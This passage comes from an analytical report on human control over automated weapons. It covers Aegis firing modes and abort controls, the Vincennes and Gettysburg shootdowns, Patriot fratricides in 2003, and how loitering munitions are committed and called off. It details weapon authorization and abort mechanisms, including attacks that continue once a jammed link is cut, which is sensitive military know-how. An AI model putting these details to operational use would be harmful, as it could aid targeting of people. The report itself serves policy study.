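| Manual | Supports the operators | Target the track, work out the firing solution and fire | No launch | Under a minute |
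| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire | No launch | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Take a positive action to fire | No launch | Not stated |
| Auto-Special | Selects matching tracks and fires | Nothing, once the weapons are live | The missile launches | A few heartbeats |

The names are misleading, because "Auto SM" still waits for a person to consent. The first three modes use management by consent, and only Auto-Special uses management by exception.

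A ship can use several modes at once because the crew assigns a mode to each doctrine statement. One statement might put aircraft under Auto SM, so that a person has to approve every shot at a target with a pilot aboard, while another puts cruise missiles under Auto-Special because they give less warning. Safety then depends on classifying targets correctly, because an aircraft misclassified as a cruise missile would fall under Auto-Special, which doesn't wait for approval.

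Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this power, but only through written orders, to the tactical action officer, who directs combat from the ship's combat information center. This leaves the decision to experienced officers. Galluch, for example, had served 18 years, including on three earlier Aegis ships, before taking command of the destroyer USS Ramage.

Galluch said that captains do not sail with weapons doctrine active unless they expect a fight, because a crew can fire quickly enough by hand against one or two threats. Automation is useful in a crowded battle, when a watch of ten or twelve people can overlook an incoming missile. They may be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions.

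In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the claim that Aegis proves navies already use fully autonomous weapons without trouble. He argues that a closer equivalent would be to put an Aegis ship in Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everyone get off. The crew's presence is a large part of what makes Auto-Special acceptable, so it matters what they can do.

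### Withholding fire and stopping a missile

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a key-operated switch that can prevent every weapon on the ship from firing. When the key is removed or turned to red, the switch cuts the voltage that would ignite the missile. Turning the key to green enables the weapons. Because the switch is hardware, a software error in Command and Decision cannot bypass it.

In the simulator, the sailors used the key even in Auto-Special. The tactical action officer left it at red with the doctrine active, turned it to green only when Galluch ordered it after a target had appeared, and turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. Scharre took this as a sign of how little the crew trusted the automation. It also meant that Auto-Special, which would otherwise have fired unless someone objected, could fire only after someone turned the key.

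That probably wouldn't last through a real saturation raid. The crew would have to leave the key at green to get the speed they wanted from Auto-Special, and Aegis would again fire unless someone stopped it. The switch also disables everything at once, so an officer who suspects that one of six incoming tracks is friendly cannot use it to spare that track without giving up the defence against the other five. The officer needs a narrower control, such as cancelling the one engagement or deactivating the doctrine statement that caused it.

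The officer in the simulator routinely turned the key back to red after each launch, so doing this evidently does not stop a missile already in flight. Aegis has a separate abort for that. In a final demonstration, Galluch's team let Auto-Special fire and then pressed a button. A few seconds later, the simulated missile was destroyed in flight and disappeared from the radar.

The ship can also interfere with an SM-2 by withholding the radar beam that the missile needs at the end of its flight. This is less certain than destroying the missile, because by the last seconds the missile may already be on a collision course and could still hit an aircraft that keeps flying straight.

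A missile with its own radar transmitter illuminates the target itself, so the ship can't stop it by turning off an illuminating beam. The ship can stop it only by sending a command, which the missile must receive. Self-guidance has a military advantage because a ship has few illuminating radars and may face many targets.

### USS Vincennes, July 3, 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain gave the order to fire, contrary to the common belief that the ship's computer chose the target and fired.

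The crew was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. The boats had fired at the ship's helicopter, and Vincennes and another American warship had chased them into Iranian waters. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so American crews in the Gulf had good reason to fear an air attack.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian military used, and followed its normal route, which led toward Vincennes. It was transmitting an IFF signal as it should. But the crew became convinced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack. According to Scharre, they confused the airliner with an F-14 that had left the same airport at about the same time. The crew sent several warnings on military and civilian frequencies and got no reply. The captain concluded that the ship was under threat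 and ordered the shot.

The information from Aegis therefore suggested an airliner, but the people interpreting it concluded that the aircraft was a fighter. The unanswered warnings seem to have strongly influenced that conclusion, though silence is weak evidence for the same reason a missing IFF reply is. An airline crew may not be listening to the right frequency or may not realize that a warning is meant for them.

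Every control that could have stopped the engagement was on the ship and under the command of a captain who wanted the missile to hit, so none of them prevented it.

Scharre argues that more automation might have prevented the disaster. Under a well-written doctrine statement, the system should not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with its transponder on, and a computer would not have been distracted by the gun battle. This argument is persuasive for Flight 655, whose transponder signal reached the ship, but the Gettysburg case is a harder test.

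### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier it was protecting. The first missile destroyed a jet, and its two crew members ejected just in time and survived. The second missile missed. The strike group was in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles.

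The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Neither the Navy's summary nor the press coverage identifies the Aegis mode in use, but investigators treated the shot as the captain's decision and judged it "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

#### How the crew lost track of the jets

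Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not properly understand when and how the aircraft would return.

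Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the night's events in Greenwich time. The strikes launched at about 5 p.m. on December 21. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down from about 6 until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

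The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed old data, failed to show replies in the encrypted military mode, or didn't match replies to the right tracks. The jets may have been replying correctly even when the ship's equipment didn't show it. Sailors had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command.

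As the jets returned, a new shift took over in the combat information center, unaware that the IFF was malfunctioning. Around the same time, the crew reduced the main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar had a fault.

Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the jets appeared as "unknown". Under weapons tight, the normal control status, an unknown track is not yet a target, but the watch then concluded that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators found the watch should have known otherwise from "multiple data points".

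#### The calls to stop

The ship's crew fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., when it was already early on December 22 in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew watched the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. They realized they were the target when the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them.

At 11:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had earlier shown as an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire. But investigators found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who oversaw the watch, did not cancel an engagement or order anyone to break engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

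The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The two accounts are compatible if the calls came from people who could see the mistake but had no authority over the cruiser's weapons. Whether the order was "cease fire" or "hold fire" also mattered, at least if Navy crews use the terms as the Army does, because only "hold fire" applies to a missile already in flight.

It was probably too late by then for the first jet, but the second had a better chance. Its crew saw the first missile explode before they saw another leave the cruiser, so someone could have used that short interval to prevent the second launch. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have done so. The cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

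#### What became of the second missile

The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners and tried to outrun the missile, and both crew members prepared to eject. They saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and they watched it explode in the water.

It is unclear whether anyone on Gettysburg tried to stop the missile. Two days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the cruiser had switched off its guidance. A year later, The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without explaining how or by whom. The other published accounts of the investigation describe a near miss and mention no abort.

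The missile probably did not self-destruct in mid-air, because the aircrew saw it explode when it reached the sea. Their account is consistent with loss of the illuminating beam, but also with an ordinary miss against a jet that was accelerating hard. Motor burnout is not evidence of an abort, because missiles often coast for the last part of their flight. The second missile is therefore poor evidence that operator abort works in combat.

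### When the person with the veto is wrong

Scharre wrote in 2018 that no accident like Vincennes had happened in nearly 30 years of Aegis deployments. He credited the crews' constant practice and tight control over weapons release, but warned that this record came mostly from peacetime. The Gettysburg incident bears out his warning, because the controls he had seen at Dahlgren were available to the fleet but depend on an officer suspecting a mistake. On Gettysburg, nobody operating them did so until at least one missile had been fired.

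A veto adds protection only if the person who holds it can notice errors that the first person misses. Suppose a captain wrongly decides to fire on 10 of every 10,000 tracks. If a second officer has separate information and catches nine of those mistakes, one wrongful shot gets through. If the second officer is looking at the same faulty display and catches only one, nine get through.

The Navy calls speaking up against a colleague's bad decision "forceful backup". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of it aboard the cruiser among the causes. Investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. This reflects worse on the Navy than if everyone had been deceived, but training and better procedures can address it. The Navy has since started 15 training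 initiatives.

On the night of December 22, the pilots knew the target was friendly, but they had only a radio. The buttons and the key were on the cruiser, where the watch believed it was under attack. When an abort depends on an outside warning, the warning must reach someone who believes it and has the authority to act while the missiles are still in flight. That night, this took longer than the missiles' flight.

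Automation might not have been a better check. Scharre's argument about Vincennes depends on the computer receiving correct data, and Gettysburg's did not. A doctrine statement that prevented fire on aircraft with a valid IFF reply could have failed for the same reason as the new watch, because the reply would not have been available to either. A rule that also used the planned return routes might have worked better if the cruiser had been given the plan.

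Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem was partly due to software and affected ships "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Until it fixes the IFF problem, the same error could give a false identification to a captain on one ship and to an automatic rule on another.

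## How Patriot batteries authorize and stop engagements

Two soldiers in a van control a Patriot battery's engagements while a third runs communications, a much smaller crew than the ten or twelve people who may be on watch in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The officer whose order led to the missile launch against the F/A-18 apparently did not mean to order one.

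### The battery and its headquarters

A Patriot battery has a radar, communications masts, a power plant, several launchers and an engagement control station, the van from which the crew runs the rest. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers about running a battery for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The tactical control officer's main job is to protect friendly aircraft, and a tactical control assistant sits at the next console. In a war zone they typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. Their screens show a map of the sky with icons for friends, foes and unknowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

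A battalion has several batteries and its own control van, the Information and Coordination Central. A tactical director there coordinates the batteries but has only a limited ability to operate their equipment remotely. Above the battalion, the chain of command passes from the Army to the Air Force, whose controlling authority gives permission to engage. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, describes this chain in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He started working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

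Higher headquarters can require its approval for each shot, but in 2003 it gave units a lot of freedom to fire at missiles. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, a battalion could launch without asking anyone above it.

### From track to launch

When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another type of object, based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF challenge. Identification, which determines whose object it is, is distinct from classification, but in Iraq the classification could determine the identification. Coalition forces did not expect a friendly ballistic missile to fly toward their own troops, so once the computer had misclassified a jet as a ballistic missile, the crew had little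 reason to check whether it was friendly.

The computer also ranks the threats. For a ballistic missile, it estimates the point of impact, and a missile that will land in empty desert doesn't need an interceptor. US Central Command, which ran the war, told Arms Control Today that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles for this reason (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

The computer recommends an engagement. The crew is supposed to consider information the computer lacks, such as reports of friendly flights in the area, and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator consents (management by consent), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes (management by exception). According to Hawley, an operator can also abort the missile in flight.

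Hawley considers the gap between the two modes much wider than this one-step difference suggests. The automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. Operators can stop the engagement, but they have few points at which to influence the computer's decision process as it runs.

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles. In early studies, Hawley concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its algorithms handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use that mode.

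During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left crews too little time to work through each step, so they switched to automatic mode. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with Patriot and relied increasingly on automatic mode after the war.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Early on March 23, local time, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired.

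The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles used worldwide rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in that mode.

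The crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic because they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The US Army meant Patriot to fight as a battalion, but this battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. British investigators thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

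The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile without asking anyone. In effect, this was a standing authorization that depended on the computer's classification of the target. Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

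Sources differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals. British investigators believed a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early, which is sensible against a real anti-radiation missile.

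The British summary doesn't name the engagement mode, but it says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone consented. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley blames both shootdowns on how the Army used the automatic mode. The public record therefore doesn't settle whether a soldier approved this shot or failed to stop it, but in either case the crew believed what the screen showed.

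### Launchers on standby and the F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check of the target before any launch. They kept the automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then track and evaluate targets automatically, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
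|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Launcher readiness thus became a safety control, much like the key on an Aegis ship. In automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, getting a launcher ready amounts to an order to fire. This is a problem because it sounds like preparation, which is all it is in semi-automatic mode.

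On April 2, two F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery mistakenly reported one of them as an Iraqi ballistic missile, and the battalion's control van made the same error. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each report made the other stations more confident, according to the Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

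Hawley writes that the tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Two missiles launched and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Press accounts of this order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for doing so. The second version fits Hawley's account better. If he is right, nobody consented to the shot, although the standby rule was meant to ensure that someone would.

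The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile, but according to Riggs, the interceptors launched before anyone checked. White saw them launch and had less than ten seconds to evade them. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and aborting in time would have been difficult. The director would have had to notice that an unintended launch had occurred, doubt a target that three stations had confirmed, and order an abort in those few seconds. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

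It isn't certain what the radars detected. Riggs reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could hardly reconstruct the events. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor then switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there. If Hawley is right, a better way of telling jets from missiles might not have saved White, because the computer was not classifying his jet.

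Operators in the same battalion did use their veto that night. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also began to show White's wingman as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was farther from the front and had more time, so its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the screen of the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Both accounts come from Riggs's unnamed Army sources. If they are accurate, these officers could stop an engagement when they had a reason for doubt and some time to act on it.

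### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On March 24, between the two shootdowns, the pilot of a US F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy air-defence system. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. This time the pilot made both the identification error and the decision to fire. Public accounts do not include how long the pilot had to decide.

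StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. No official account confirms this. If it is true, the battery was operating under management by exception with nobody at the console to stop an engagement.

The self-defence rule was hard to give up because anti-radiation missiles were a real threat to Patriot radars. The day after a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, an American jet fired one that hit a Patriot radar.

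### What the 18 percent measures

Hawley calculates that 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides. US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

The denominator is the number of engagements by US Patriot units, not the number of interceptors launched or friendly flights. Interceptors are a different count because a battery may fire more than one at a target. Patriot units had launched 24 by April 9, according to UPI (2003). Dividing by the number of friendly flights, about 41,000, would give one aircraft shot down for every 20,500 flights, or 0.005 percent.

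The second figure is more useful to a pilot assessing the risk of a single mission. The first gives a commander the share of Patriot's firings that were at its own side, but it rests on very few cases. One fewer fratricide would have made it 10 percent, and one more would have made it 25 percent.

In Hawley's view, the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. Patriot's culture stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix this and the warnings did not reach the training courses. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its own board of inquiry criticized the training for its "rote drills". *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the board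 also called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. A crew trained to complete a checklist is poorly prepared for a case like the Tornado, which met every criterion on the list.

Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he was hardly neutral. But the Defense Science Board, which had no such history, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Not every soldier trusted it, though. Riggs watched a battalion commander demand that a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explain the false missiles on the screens. On another occasion, a Raytheon employee burst into the battalion's operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

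### Why rare targets make false alarms common

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of hostile missiles, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1. With so few real targets, even a very accurate computer will produce many false alarms.

If the computer recognizes all nine missiles but mistakes a small fraction *f* of the 41,000 friendly flights for missiles, it raises nine correct alarms and 41,000 × *f* false ones. The error rates below are invented, but the numbers of flights and missiles come from the board.

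| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 205 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 2 | 9 | 19% |

In the middle row, the computer correctly identifies 99.95 percent of friendly flights, yet more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. A crew that fires at every alarm would shoot down about 20 friendly aircraft. The bottom row is close to what happened in 2003, when Patriots shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights and nearly a fifth of their engagements were fratricides.

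The problem was harder in practice because many batteries could observe the same flight. The coalition had about 60 batteries, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a million observations would produce ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles.

The Army wanted an automatic mode for a war with many incoming missiles, perhaps 200 alongside 2,000 friendly flights. At an error rate of 1 in 2,000, the computer would raise 200 real alarms and one false one. A crew would be right to trust it, and checking every alarm by hand might let missiles through. The computer is equally accurate in both wars, so to choose a mode, a commander also has to know how many real targets to expect.

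The example assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a broken transponder answers none of the batteries that challenge it, and interference can affect several radars at once. False alarms therefore tend to come in groups, and a crew can easily mistake them for confirmation of a real threat, as happened with the F/A-18.

Riggs says hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war, many where there was no aircraft at all. By that count, nearly all the alarms were false, yet US units fired at only two friendly aircraft. Crews and procedures must have screened out most of the errors, which is some evidence that human control helped prevent mistaken engagements.

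### What changed after 2003

The Air Force acted first, after the second shootdown, by taking away the batteries' authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence, and requiring its specific approval for each shot. This protected pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to engage after the change.

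Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine of the same year gives an example in which missile batteries themselves decide whether to engage ballistic missiles, so commanders can apparently change who holds this authority.

The Army replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley says it works like putting the launchers on standby but without the drawback. It presumably also keeps an order to prepare the launchers from acting as an order to fire.

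Other changes dealt with information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and better software for classifying objects and matching tracks from different radars. Beyond these changes, the Defense Science Board called for greater operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a fix for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

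In 2006 the Army also tested moving the decision to fire from the battery's van to a larger Fire Coordination Center at the battalion, modelled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The test included new software as well. Hawley, whose team observed it, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not trained well enough, so it was hard to tell how much the new arrangement helped.

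Training changed the least. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team showed the Army how to build expertise through repeated practice on hard cases with expert feedback. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but mostly did not adopt the method.

By 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right. But training courses were not much longer, soldiers still left their posts before becoming proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. He also called it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He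 still wanted to keep the automatic mode because he thought a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed two years later were less worried about blind trust. They ranked eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, placing incomplete understanding of the system first and automation bias (accepting the computer's recommendation without critical thought) second to last. Most said their training had repeatedly warned them about automation bias. The warrant officers, who specialize in the system, worried about it more than the others. The sample is too small to prove much, but soldiers who don't understand the system are also less able to notice when it is wrong.

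The same study describes the Army's plan to connect Patriot with other radars and launchers in one system. This should help a battery as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado. It would help less in a case like the F/A-18, unless the additional sensors can help identify a false track and not just repeat it.

Patriot interceptors can also endanger people far from the target. On March 9, 2026, an explosion damaged homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) judges with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor was passing overhead at the time, and notes the absence of debris from an Iranian drone. Aborting an interceptor over a city does not remove this danger, because debris still falls.

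## How loitering munitions are committed, redirected and called off

The operator of a loitering munition who doubts its target after launch may have minutes or hours to act, because the weapon flies to an area and circles there before it attacks. A Patriot crew in the same position has seconds. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines these munitions as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over, detect and crash into targets. Unlike a large armed drone, which fires a missile and flies home, a loitering munition carries the warhead in its body and destroys itself in the attack.

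### What waiting in the air changes

A loitering munition is committed to an attack when it starts its final dive, whereas a missile is usually committed at launch. Until the dive, an operator with a working data link can inspect the target, send the munition somewhere else or leave it circling. Some designs can also pull out of the dive and resume circling. An operator in doubt therefore loses much less by calling off a loitering munition than an air-defence crew does by destroying its own interceptor. The operator can try again with the same munition, but the crew has lost the interceptor and may have let an attacker through.

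Information gathered before launch also goes stale while the munition loiters. A truck at 50 km/h crosses a search area 10 km wide in 12 minutes, and the larger munitions can fly for nine hours. Unless a person looks at the target just before the dive, the attack rests on a judgment that may be nine hours old. Whether loitering strengthens or weakens human control therefore depends mostly on who picks the target at the end.

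### Harpy: people choose an area and a class of radar

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs a route, an area to circle and the frequency bands of the radars to attack. The Harpy flies there, scans for those frequencies, and dives on a matching transmitter without anyone having to approve that individual target.

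In the original Harpy design, the crew's control ends at launch. The munition can automatically abort an attack and return to circling if the radar stops transmitting, but this mainly saves the munition for another attempt, and the radar's crew triggers it. The abort does not protect a friendly radar that keeps transmitting in a programmed band. The Harpy also has no camera, so it cannot detect people standing next to the antenna.

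Losing the link doesn't affect a weapon that doesn't need one. In the early 2000s IAI developed a link for the Harpy so that an operator could designate targets remotely. If the link is used, the operator has a part in the final choice.

Directive 3000.09 governs only US forces, but its definitions are also useful for assessing foreign weapons. Under them, the Harpy is autonomous because a frequency band describes a type of radar rather than a discrete group of targets. It would need senior approval twice. A commander could fairly dispute this classification when crews already know the target radar is in the area, but only if no other matching radar might be there.

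### Harop and Switchblade: an operator commits on video

IAI unveiled the Harop in 2009. It has a camera and a two-way data link, and an attack normally goes like this:

1. The ground station programs the Harop to fly to a holding area and circle there.
2. The operator picks one of the circling munitions and sends it toward the target area.
3. The operator studies the video, selects a target and orders the attack.
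4. The Harop tracks the target and dives.
5. If something changes, the operator can break off the dive and attack again later.

The Harop uses management by consent. The operator authorizes an attack on one visible target shortly before impact, and can call off the attack until the Harop is too low to pull out of its dive.

The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, works in much the same way for a foot soldier. The operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the munition there. Once the operator designates a target, the Switchblade follows it even if it moves. This automation leaves the operator freer to watch for a reason to call off the attack.

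The operator can abort an attack only while the data link to the munition works. If the link fails before the operator has chosen a target, the munition has nothing to attack and can circle, ditch or self-destruct. If it fails during the dive, the designer must have decided in advance whether the munition continues because a person approved the attack or breaks off because nobody can stop it any longer. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation, but that claim does not cover the operator's link, which is a separate signal.

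Used this way, both weapons are semi-autonomous under US policy and exempt from senior review. The Harop's status is less clear because it can also home on radar signals. IAI describes it as having a human in the loop, but Bode and Watts think it may be able to attack without human assessment. If so, it would need senior review.

### Molniya: the tracker finishes the attack

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator finds a target on video and locks on to it. The onboard computer then tracks the target as a moving, high-contrast object in the image and steers toward it, without recognizing whether it is a tank or a truck. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drone continues the attack.

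Suppose an operator locks a drone on to a truck and, as the drone gets closer, notices a red cross on the truck's roof. With a working link, the operator can presumably still steer the drone away. But if the defenders have a jammer near the truck and it has just cut the link, the operator can no longer do so, and the drone hits the ambulance.

The Molniya is nevertheless semi-autonomous under US policy, because a person selected the target. Even the 2012 rule on lost communications would have allowed it, since that rule barred only attacks on new targets. If two vehicles cross and the tracker jumps from one to the other, that is a malfunction, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

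| | Harpy | Harop and Switchblade | Molniya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people authorize | Any radar in chosen frequency bands within an area | One target seen on video | One target seen on video |
| Until when they can stop it | Launch, in the original design | Late in the dive, if the link works | Late in the dive, or until the link fails |
| If the link fails | No effect | No new attack; a dive in progress may stop or continue, depending on the design | A locked-on attack continues |
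| US category | Autonomous; senior review | Semi-autonomous as normally used | Semi-autonomous |

### Advertised aborts and actual ones

Manufacturers promote the abort function heavily. In its Harop brochure, IAI (2025) lists an "attack and abort capability" and describes human control as a way to avoid collateral damage. The company made a stronger claim for the smaller Mini Harpy, which it said gives operators control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage", as Janes reported. An attack cannot literally be stopped at any stage, because the command takes time to reach the aircraft, which then needs time to turn.

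Public evidence that operators abort attacks in combat is much harder to find, partly because governments choose what to publish. When Azerbaijan fought Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, it celebrated its drones in daily posts on its defence ministry's website and on big screens in Baku. A destroyed radar makes better publicity than an aborted attack. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that aborts are rare, but it also leaves outsiders reliant on manufacturers' claims about how well the abort feature works in combat.

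Footage of a hit doesn't show how people authorized it. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them toward Armenian air defences. When the radars switched on to track the biplanes, Harops homed in on the signals. The explosions would look the same whether an operator checked each radar on video before the dive or the Harops attacked by themselves, as a Harpy would.

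### What Bode and Watts found

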